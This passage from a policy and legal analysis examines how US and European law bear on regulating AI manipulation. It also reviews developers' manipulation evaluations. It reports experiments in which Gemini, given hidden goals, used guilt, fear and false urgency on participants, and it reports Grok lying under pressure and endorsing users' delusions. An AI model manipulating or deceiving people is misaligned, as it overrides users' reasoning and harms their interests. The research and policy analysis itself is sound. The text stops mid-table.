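The loosest test is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this fact.

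It has become harder to predict when a disclosure qualifies for the *Zauderer* test. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, later upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. But as Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, courts have rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

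The Constitution also protects most lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely said at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Four of the six justices rejected a general First Amendment exception for false statements, and the other two reached the same result by a less demanding test. Governments can still punish fraud, defamation and perjury, which involve specific harms that the law recognises. A state can therefore prosecute someone who uses a chatbot to defraud people of their savings, but it will have much more trouble prosecuting someone who uses one to change people's political opinions with lies.

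A law that makes developers report on bioweapons risk also compels speech, but the state's interest in preventing mass death is obviously compelling, and the danger comes from the weapon a recipe could help someone build. Persuasion causes harm by changing what a listener believes or does, and the First Amendment protects efforts to change people's minds. A state that wants to regulate persuasion has to explain which changes of mind are illegitimate, and a court will suspect that officials are choosing the ones they dislike.

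### Reports on disinformation: *X Corp. v. Bonta*

The case closest to a reporting duty on manipulation concerned social media. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they treated categories of content including hate speech, extremism, harassment, "disinformation or misinformation" and "foreign political interference". Platforms had to state whether and how they defined each category, describe their policies, and count the posts they had flagged and removed. Penalties ran up to $15,000 per violation per day.

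X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued in 2023. A district judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, reasoning that it only required the companies to describe their existing policies. On 4 September 2024 a Ninth Circuit panel disagreed and ordered a preliminary injunction to block the provisions on these categories while the case continued.

Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, wrote that the reports were not commercial speech because they were not advertisements and they made a company reveal its opinion on contested questions, such as whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. He reached this conclusion even though a platform without a policy could simply report that it had none. When California argued that it wanted only transparency, Smith replied, "transparency into what?" He compared the requirement to a law that made a company disclose its managers' political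 affiliations, which would not be commercial speech even though customers might want to know them.

The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny, which California did not try to satisfy. Smith suggested that the state could have asked platforms whether they moderate certain categories of content without making them define those categories, or asked for a sample of removed posts, though he did not decide whether those rules would be constitutional. In February 2025 California settled the case and accepted a permanent bar on enforcing the disputed provisions. The duty to post terms of service, which X had not challenged on appeal, remained in force.

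A report on AI manipulation would probably use some of the same categories, because describing the risk a model poses to elections would be hard without deciding what counts as disinformation.

### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted a parody video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself the "ultimate diversity hire". California Governor Newsom cited the video when he signed AB 2839, although legislators had introduced the bill months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). The law banned maliciously distributing deceptive digital content about candidates near an election. It allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's video, that label would have filled the screen. A companion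 law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates.

Kohls sued, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck down both laws in August 2025. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He also ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025, quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025).

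California appealed in September 2025. The two sides filed briefs on AB 2655 in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by HLLI, the legal non-profit that represents Kohls. Kohls's lawyers argue that this law also violates the First Amendment, so the appeal could still produce a ruling on free speech.

Minnesota's law is harsher in one respect, because it makes it a crime to share a deepfake in set periods before a party convention or an election, if the person knows it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. X sued in 2025. The court put X's constitutional claims on hold while an appeals court considered a related case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On 2 December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230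 claim, according to FindLaw. The ruling did not address the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

In a related appeal in February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota, refused to block the state's ban on political deepfakes. It refused because one of the challengers, state representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Delay also counted against Elon Musk's company xAI when it challenged Minnesota's separate ban on AI "nudification". The judge wrote that a company fearing irreparable harm would have acted more quickly, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). After these rulings, the political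 deepfake ban remained in force, but no court had found that it complied with the First Amendment.

These deepfake laws all punish people or platforms for spreading particular messages. A duty to test a model and report the results does not restrict anyone's message, so *X Corp. v. Bonta* is the more relevant precedent. Still, Mendez's ruling suggests that a judge will not accept protecting elections as a sufficient reason for a broad rule against deception.

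### Is a chatbot's output speech, and whose?

The deepfake cases involved human speakers. If a chatbot's own words are not speech, a state could regulate a manipulative chatbot much as it regulates a faulty appliance.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, the Free Speech Center reports. A developer could therefore raise a free-speech defence even if the output counted as neither its own speech nor the model's.

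TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged the court to go further. It argued that a language model has no intent or expressive purpose because it generates text by statistical methods. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, called Conway's analysis of the issue cursory and noted that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades.

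At a September 2026 event in Washington held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), several lawyers discussed whose rights are at stake. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, emphasized listeners' rights, saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no First Amendment rights himself. He argued that developers also have rights because they make expressive choices, such as whether a model has a sense of humour or how strongly it disagrees with users. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of a developer's choices are expressive but many are not. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that users and developers have significant interests, but stressed that First Amendment rights have always had limits.

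Whether a court upholds a law on manipulation depends heavily on which of these rights it recognises. If training a model to flatter people is an editorial choice, a state will need a very strong reason to forbid it. If the rights belong mainly to listeners, the state has a better argument against influence that people cannot detect, because they can hardly weigh a message whose purpose is hidden from them. The state would still struggle to restrict a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate, since many users want to hear political arguments.

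*Garcia* has settled, along with similar suits in four states, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so no appeals court will review Conway's order. The issue has already returned in another federal case, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

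### A persuasion clause in SB 53

Suppose California added a sentence to SB 53 requiring large developers, before releasing a frontier model, to test how far the model can change people's political opinions, publish the results, assess the risk of harmful manipulation and describe what they have done to reduce that risk.

The most useful guide from 2026 is a case about training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets behind their models, including who owns them and roughly how large they are. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely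 Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had presented more evidence.

A company challenging the persuasion clause would argue that California had repeated its mistake in *X Corp. v. Bonta* by picking a politically charged category and ordering companies to give their views on it. To report on "harmful manipulation", a developer must decide which of its model's arguments are manipulative, and on topics such as immigration or vaccines that decision is political. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court refused to treat those reports as commercial speech because they required businesses to give opinions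 on harmful content and reduce children's exposure to it. The last two duties in the persuasion clause are very similar to these requirements.

The company could add that even the test results are controversial, because researchers disagree about whether opinion shifts in an experiment are good evidence of effects on an election. If strict scrutiny applied, the company could argue that California has the less restrictive alternative of testing released models itself, since anyone can test one on volunteers.

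In reply, California would want to distinguish running a test, which is conduct, from expressing an opinion. Governments make companies test cars and medicines before selling them, and a developer has no obvious free-speech right to avoid learning what its product does. A result such as "an average shift of six points after a ten-minute conversation" is a fact about that product, more like a phone's radiation level than a policy on hate speech. The result also has commercial value, because a marketing firm may prefer a more persuasive model and a school a less persuasive one. Bernal accepted that some people would use AB 2013's disclosures to judge a model's political bias, but this was only one possible use and did not make the law political.

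An outside brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) makes a more general argument that would help California, that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something and that *Zauderer* should govern disclosures about AI. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and as citizens. That reasoning fits persuasion well, but a state would be wise to emphasize the benefit to consumers, because defending a report on persuasion as a protection for democracy makes the report look less commercial.

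Under current case law, the duty to test would probably survive, and the duty to publish results would have a fair chance, especially if the tests also covered topics outside politics. The Ninth Circuit would probably strike down the duty to assess "harmful manipulation". California could reduce that risk by requesting transcripts and scores and letting others judge them, which resembles Smith's suggestion of a sample of removed posts. A cap on a model's persuasive ability would be even harder to defend, since it would directly restrict what the model could write for its users.

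The appeal over AB 2013 could change these odds. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The article quotes an opponent of the suit, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who thought such a victory unlikely but potentially very damaging. If that happened, California would have to defend bioweapons reports under strict scrutiny too, though it would have a far stronger interest in requiring them than in requiring reports on persuasion.

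### Did free-speech law keep manipulation out of SB 53?

The timing somewhat supports the inference. *X Corp. v. Bonta* was recent and had been expensive for the state when Senator Wiener and his colleagues were drafting SB 53, and Mendez struck down AB 2839 a month before Newsom signed their bill. A careful drafter would have known that a clause on manipulation risked a lawsuit from at least one AI developer, since Musk's companies had already challenged several state laws on speech.

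Other evidence suggests that the courts were not the reason for the omission. SB 1047 did not name manipulation either, and the legislature passed it in August 2024, while the district court's decision in California's favour still stood. Newsom signed both deepfake laws about two weeks after the state lost to X in the Ninth Circuit, so the ruling had not deterred him from regulating political speech. The influence of the working group's report is another possible explanation, unrelated to the courts.

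The First Amendment may thus better explain why nobody added manipulation to the list in 2025 than why the list originally omitted it. This is a plausible guess that internal drafts or a statement by Wiener could confirm or refute.

### How states draft around the problem

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has a section headed "Manipulation of Human Behavior". The section bans anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

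An earlier Texas bill, HB 1709, had closely followed Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques that impair people's decisions. The final text drops this language. Its ban depends only on what the developer or deployer was trying to make people do, not on how the system influences them or whether it bypasses their judgement. This brings the ban closer to conduct that American states can already punish. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish speech that aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it upheld a federal ban on "encouraging" illegal immigration by reading the word narrowly, to mean soliciting or helping with a crime.

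The Texas Act's provision on self-harm is less secure, because suicide is not a crime. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court heard the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide and kept only the ban on assisting it. A court that followed this reasoning could apply the Texas Act to a chatbot that supplies a method of suicide, but not to one that only offers encouragement.

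The safer wording also leaves out most of what Europeans mean by manipulation. A chatbot that presses a grieving man to buy a subscription isn't urging him to commit a crime, and neither is a network of accounts posing as pensioners that tells people how to vote. A developer whose model accidentally learned to encourage self-harm is probably not liable either, since the developer didn't intend this. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation.

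Under Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, developers publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, and the state does not declare which models or outputs are good or bad, according to the law firm Akerman. Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, tie disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A state could write a rule on persuasion testing that meets these conditions, but the rule would have to avoid the word "harmful", which is central to the European category.

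### Why European law allows more

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects freedom of expression, but its second paragraph allows states to limit it on listed grounds, including national security, public safety, health and the rights of others. Any limit must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", which the European Court of Human Rights treats largely as a question of proportionality. Judges weigh the harm the state wants to prevent against the burden on the speaker, without the American presumption that a content-based rule is invalid. The EU is not a party to the Convention, but all its members are, and the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights gives free expression at least the same protection.

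The difference is clearest in cases about elections. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The government had argued that without the ban, wealthy groups could distort public debate. An American court would almost certainly have struck down such a law.

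But European judges do not accept every limit. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a Ukrainian court had given a lawyer a suspended prison sentence because, shortly before an election, he handed out copies of a forged newspaper reporting that the president had died. The European court found that this violated Article 10, which it held does not forbid people to pass on information they strongly suspect is untrue.

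If someone challenged the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, the ban would therefore have to pass a proportionality test, and its requirement of significant harm would make it more likely to pass. The Code of Practice should pass more easily, because it requires developers to assess and reduce a risk but doesn't punish anyone for a particular message. If a developer limited its model's persuasive ability so much that the model refused to discuss politics, users might have a complaint under Article 10, and a court would have to weigh their loss against protecting the vote.

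## Google DeepMind and other developers: thresholds for harmful manipulation

Neither California nor the European Union has decided how manipulative a model can be before its developer must withhold it. The EU Code leaves that decision to developers. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its policy in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. Google DeepMind has since tested Gemini models for manipulation on thousands of people.

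### The wording of the threshold

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the new critical capability level in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of people's interactions with the model. Such misuse must also be reasonably likely to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

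Most of these phrases narrow the threshold. One successful conversation is not systematic, and a shift of two points on a hundred-point scale is presumably not substantial. The model has to change both beliefs and behaviour, whereas the EU Code's definition covers either. "Additional" means beyond what would happen without generative AI. If fraudsters would have cheated 10,000 people anyway and a model helped them cheat 15,000, only the extra 5,000 victims count.

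Google DeepMind does not define "severe scale" by a number of deaths or a sum of money. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists possible economic, physical and psychological harms from manipulation, along with harms to society such as the degradation of democracy. A stolen election could therefore count, though it would not under California's SB 53.

The threshold is in the framework's misuse section, alongside CBRN and cyberattack, and covers people who use a model to manipulate others. A chatbot that manipulates its users because flattery was rated highly in training would fall outside the category as Google DeepMind describes it, unless someone was exploiting that tendency.

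Google DeepMind calls the threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is so new, and it warns that the wording may change substantially. A model that reaches the threshold still needs safeguards and a safety case before external release, as it would at any other misuse threshold. When staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they may consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public. A competitor's release of such a model could therefore make it easier for Google DeepMind to release its own.

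### Security and the speed of harm

Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" for a model at this threshold. The research institute RAND devised the scale, and Google DeepMind uses the plus sign to indicate added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for example through background checks on staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response.

The company recommends the same security level for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, but for different reasons. Some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so a leak of the model's weights could do great damage, but the poorly resourced groups that would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Google DeepMind argues that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It concludes that security measures that would greatly hinder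 innovation are not justified.

OpenAI may also have counted the slowness of persuasion's harms against including it, since its criteria require that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it. Google DeepMind considered slowness only in deciding how much security a manipulative model needs. That use is more natural, because slow harm can still be severe.

Google DeepMind does not name the social defences it relies on, which weakens its argument. Journalists, fact-checkers and platform moderators can respond to a public campaign, but they cannot see private conversations with a chatbot, the setting the threshold describes.

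### What changed in version 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, notes that this version was the only update without a press release. The wording of the manipulation threshold stayed the same. The company's change log lists Security Level 2+ as an enhancement for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds.

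The main addition was a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set one for CBRN and another for models that might evade human control. It set none for manipulation but said it might add more as its threat modelling develops. A model that helped criminals cheat a few thousand people out of their savings might therefore reach no threshold in the framework, although Google's other safety policies would still apply.

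Version 3.1 also dropped the "exploratory" label from misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and merged that category with AI research and development. Manipulation is now the only risk whose threshold has the label. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed 3.1 as the newest version.

### The test before the release of Gemini 3 Pro

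Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was the first model for which Google DeepMind reported detailed manipulation results under the new threshold. The company measured whether the model changed people's minds (efficacy) and how often it tried manipulative tactics (propensity).

For the efficacy test, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific. 421 of them talked to a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a particular position and given a set of optional manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and researchers checked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

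Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but its difference from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold, let alone the critical capability level.

In the propensity test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when simply helping a user reach a decision. In some of these conversations, another chatbot played the user. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the extra tactics made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring them.

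This increase could not have changed the verdict by itself. The framework is concerned with harmful outcomes, so Google DeepMind judges whether a model is near the threshold mainly by how effectively it manipulates people. A model could use more manipulative methods without coming any closer to the threshold if those methods did not work.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported efficacy as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The largest effect on beliefs was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. If 20% of flashcard readers changed their minds (odds of 1 to 4), an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of chatbot users changed theirs.

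An effect of that size is substantial, so the alert threshold matters, but the model card does not give it. Outsiders can learn that Google DeepMind considers 3.6 acceptable, but not whether it would accept 4 or how it estimated expected real-world harm from an experimental odds ratio.

### Nine studies in three countries

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a much larger set of experiments on Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies, with one each on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

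They assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the person against a policy, and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention these tactics, and it was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. In the third, people turned over cards with one-sided information and did not talk to the model. Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges.

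In the policy studies, participants could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a further bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two dietary supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the civic groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

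| Subject | Where the chatbot did better than the cards | Effect of explicit instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, petition signing | No significant difference |
| Finance | Strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs, staking the bonus | Strengthened beliefs more often; otherwise no significant difference |
| Health | Reversing beliefs, but only with explicit instructions | Without them, the chatbot strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did |

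The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest mundane reasons for the difference. The health cards were written as reviews from focus groups, which readers may have found especially convincing. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given.

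Results in India also differed significantly from those in the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often in the health and policy studies, but were more likely to act by signing up or giving money.

These findings weaken the conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. The test used only people in the UK and measured donations and petitions, the same actions as in the policy studies. Four months later, Google DeepMind's researchers found that effects were stronger in finance than in policy and that results from one country may not hold in another. The conclusion could still be right, but the evidence for it was narrower than the threshold, which covers several "high stakes contexts".

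### How often a model manipulates and how often it works

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. They checked this model's results against thousands of human annotations.

Gemini used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its messages when explicitly instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had no such instructions but still had a hidden goal to pursue. This shows that if a company gives a chatbot an innocent-looking instruction to promote something, the chatbot may sometimes manipulate people as well. Because of the hidden goal, the 8.8% figure does not measure how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use.

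Using the tactics more than three times as often made little difference to the outcome. In the policy studies, the model changed minds about equally well in both conditions. People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it maligned some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect which people led the model to use which tactics. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

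Because the link between tactics and results is weak, a company that wants to know whether its model can manipulate people has to test it on people, which takes longer than running an automated benchmark. Akbulut and colleagues raised the possibility that developers could skip these experiments and count tactics automatically before each release, but their findings are evidence against it.

The efficacy test also cannot distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Google DeepMind's threshold also requires severe harm, which the experiments do not measure because the researchers could not ethically cause it.

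Google DeepMind's own publications define harmful manipulation in different ways. Akbulut and colleagues consider all manipulation harmful in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning. King, announcing the same study, defined harmful manipulation by the harmful choices that result. The framework is closer to King's definition. Changing the framework's wording could therefore make tests of what the model does matter more than tests of what happens to people.

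### What the experiments leave out

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation about a fictional fund differs greatly from one about a person's life savings. They tested only text, and only cases where the model itself does the persuading. Their results therefore offer little evidence about people who use a model to write material for an influence campaign, as the lobby group with 5,000 fake pensioners did. They also did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, so the case of the widower and his chatbot falls outside their study.

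Google DeepMind plans to fill some of these gaps. King wrote that the company would next look at audio, video, images and models that act on a user's behalf, and was exploring how to study deeply held personal beliefs ethically. The company also released its materials so other developers can repeat the experiments.

The threshold also leaves out whether a model agrees to help. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without tricks to get round its safeguards.

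The outside testers Google DeepMind hired before release reached a milder conclusion. They ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The two results may not conflict, because the testers could have used different prompts and a stricter definition of "harmful".

If Kowal and colleagues are right, the company with an explicit threshold for manipulation had the model most willing to attempt it, while two companies with no such threshold in their voluntary policies had trained their models to refuse. That company's framework did not prevent this because it requires safeguards against manipulation only once a model is capable enough to cause severe harm. A company's ordinary content rules cover whether its model should refuse to argue for terrorism.

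### Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section of about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with roughly three for Gemini 3 Pro. The section is longer than the report's coverage of either cybersecurity or CBRN. Most of it assesses the model against the critical capability level, and it also covers threat models and independent external testing.

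The same report's chapter on misuse safeguards examines how well the safeguards cover cyber and CBRN misuse and resist attempts to bypass them, but it has no corresponding section on manipulation. Google DeepMind thus puts considerable effort into measuring how manipulative its model could be, but less into checking whether its safeguards would stop someone from using that ability.

### xAI, Anthropic and the other signatories

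xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code. It also assesses "harmful manipulation", with far less effort. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the danger as a model with superhuman ability to manipulate beliefs, which people could use for large-scale disinformation or to erode society's ability to tell what is true. To test for this, xAI ran one automated game.

The game was MakeMeSay, the codeword game that OpenAI had also used. Grok had 15 turns to beat a non-reasoning version of Grok 3 Mini. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI reasoned that a model that does badly at such a simple game is unlikely to pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

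The reasoning depends on the game being an easier version of the real task. But slipping a word into a conversation is a different skill from changing someone's politics, and a model could be good at political persuasion even if it played the game poorly. No people took part in the game. The card also gives no win rate at which xAI would consider the risk serious.

Some of xAI's more relevant results appear elsewhere in the card, under loss of control. In one test, Grok 4.20 lied under pressure in 27% of cases, compared with 43% for Grok 4. In another, it endorsed users' delusions in 2% of conversations, down from 4%. These tests give better evidence than the codeword game of what might happen to a vulnerable user, though they don't measure whether anyone believed the model.

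Anthropic names manipulation of the public only in its Frontier Compliance Framework, not in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It had added the category to the framework by July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. EU law is the most likely reason for the addition, since SB 53 does not name manipulation.

Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves out manipulation, although the company's definition of catastrophe would allow it to be included. The definition covers the destabilisation of global systems, which a model that could turn a population against its government might well cause. Anthropic presumably considers such a model too remote, or the other dangers more urgent.

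Other signatories, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, must assess manipulation in any model the Code's safety chapter covers. Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still requires it to assess the systemic risks of its most capable models, but Meta can choose another way to show compliance, and it has not accepted the Code's rule that manipulation is always one of those risks.

### Writing tiers for manipulation

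Signatories must write down measurable risk tiers for manipulation, which few companies have experience doing. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has published a template called *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). It is written for a hypothetical developer, is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and includes example wording and blanks to fill in. Manipulation is one of its four primary risk categories, alongside CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. METR put the text in the public domain, so any company can copy it, but cautions that it does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

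Google DeepMind's experiments suggest what a company might write in such a document. The following tiers are an invented example.

| Tier | What the tests show | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talking to the model changes minds no more than reading arguments for the same side | Tests again with the next major model |
| 2 | The model beats written arguments on some subjects, and some people stake small sums on its advice | Tests more countries and subjects, and monitors use |
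| 3 | In several countries, many people make costly choices on its advice that they would otherwise have rejected | Adds safeguards and brings in outside testers before release |
| 4 | It does the same to experienced officials who know they are talking to an AI | Withholds the model |

Gemini 3 Pro would be at Tier 2 on this scale. It outperformed the cards in the policy and finance studies, and participants in the finance studies were more likely to stake their bonus after talking to it. Tiers 3 and 4 would satisfy the Code's requirement for at least one tier above the model's current level.

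Researchers also cannot test Tier 3 directly, however it is worded, because they would have to talk volunteers into choices that really hurt them. Cybersecurity testers can let a model attack a dummy network without harming anyone. Manipulation tests need human targets, so researchers have to use small stakes and invented products, then estimate what would happen with large stakes. If a model barely beats a set of flashcards, its developer can still place it below Tier 3 with some confidence. That placement becomes less certain as test results improve, which is also when the developer most needs to know whether the model has reached Tier 3.

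### A real assessment or a named heading?

The published documents partly support the suspicion that the EU duty leads companies to do little more than add a heading on harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2026 compliance document named the risk but set no tiers for it, and xAI used only one game as a test for it. Both companies could still truthfully tell a regulator that they address the risk.

Google DeepMind's assessment is far more serious, but not solely because of the Code. The company's experiments build on an analysis of manipulative mechanisms that a group including several of its researchers published in April 2024, seven months before the first draft of the Code. Flynn and colleagues also presented the threshold as a product of that research. The timing still suggests some European influence, since the threshold appeared ten weeks after the final Code. It also has the same name the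 Code uses, and Akbulut and colleagues discuss both the Code and the AI Act in explaining their definitions.

The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations may have more effect on companies that would not otherwise have studied manipulation. Before March 2026, a company could plausibly argue that no established method existed. Google DeepMind then published one, along with the materials needed to repeat it. xAI released its Grok 4.20 card twelve days later, too soon to have adopted the method. But a signatory that relies on a codeword game for its next model will find it harder to claim that its evaluation is state of the art.

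Cost is also a weak reason for not running studies with people. The experiment behind the Gemini 3 Pro verdict needed 610 online volunteers, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. Time is a larger obstacle, because companies now release new models every few weeks and a study with people can't keep up with every version. Companies could run one study for each major model and use quicker tests to check whether later versions have changed much, as Google DeepMind's framework already allows.

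The AI Office can judge what the companies have done better than the public can, because it sees the Model Reports and can demand more information. A company whose published model card contains two paragraphs on manipulation may have given the Office much more detail. If it has not, the Office can ask which tier the model is in, what result would have put it in the next one, and who chose that threshold.

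## What experiments and field evidence show about AI persuasion

Anyone who sets a threshold for manipulation needs to know how strongly models change minds. Models now persuade people better than skilled human persuaders do in paid experiments, but researchers have so far found much smaller effects in elections and everyday use.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model without being told which,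 and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
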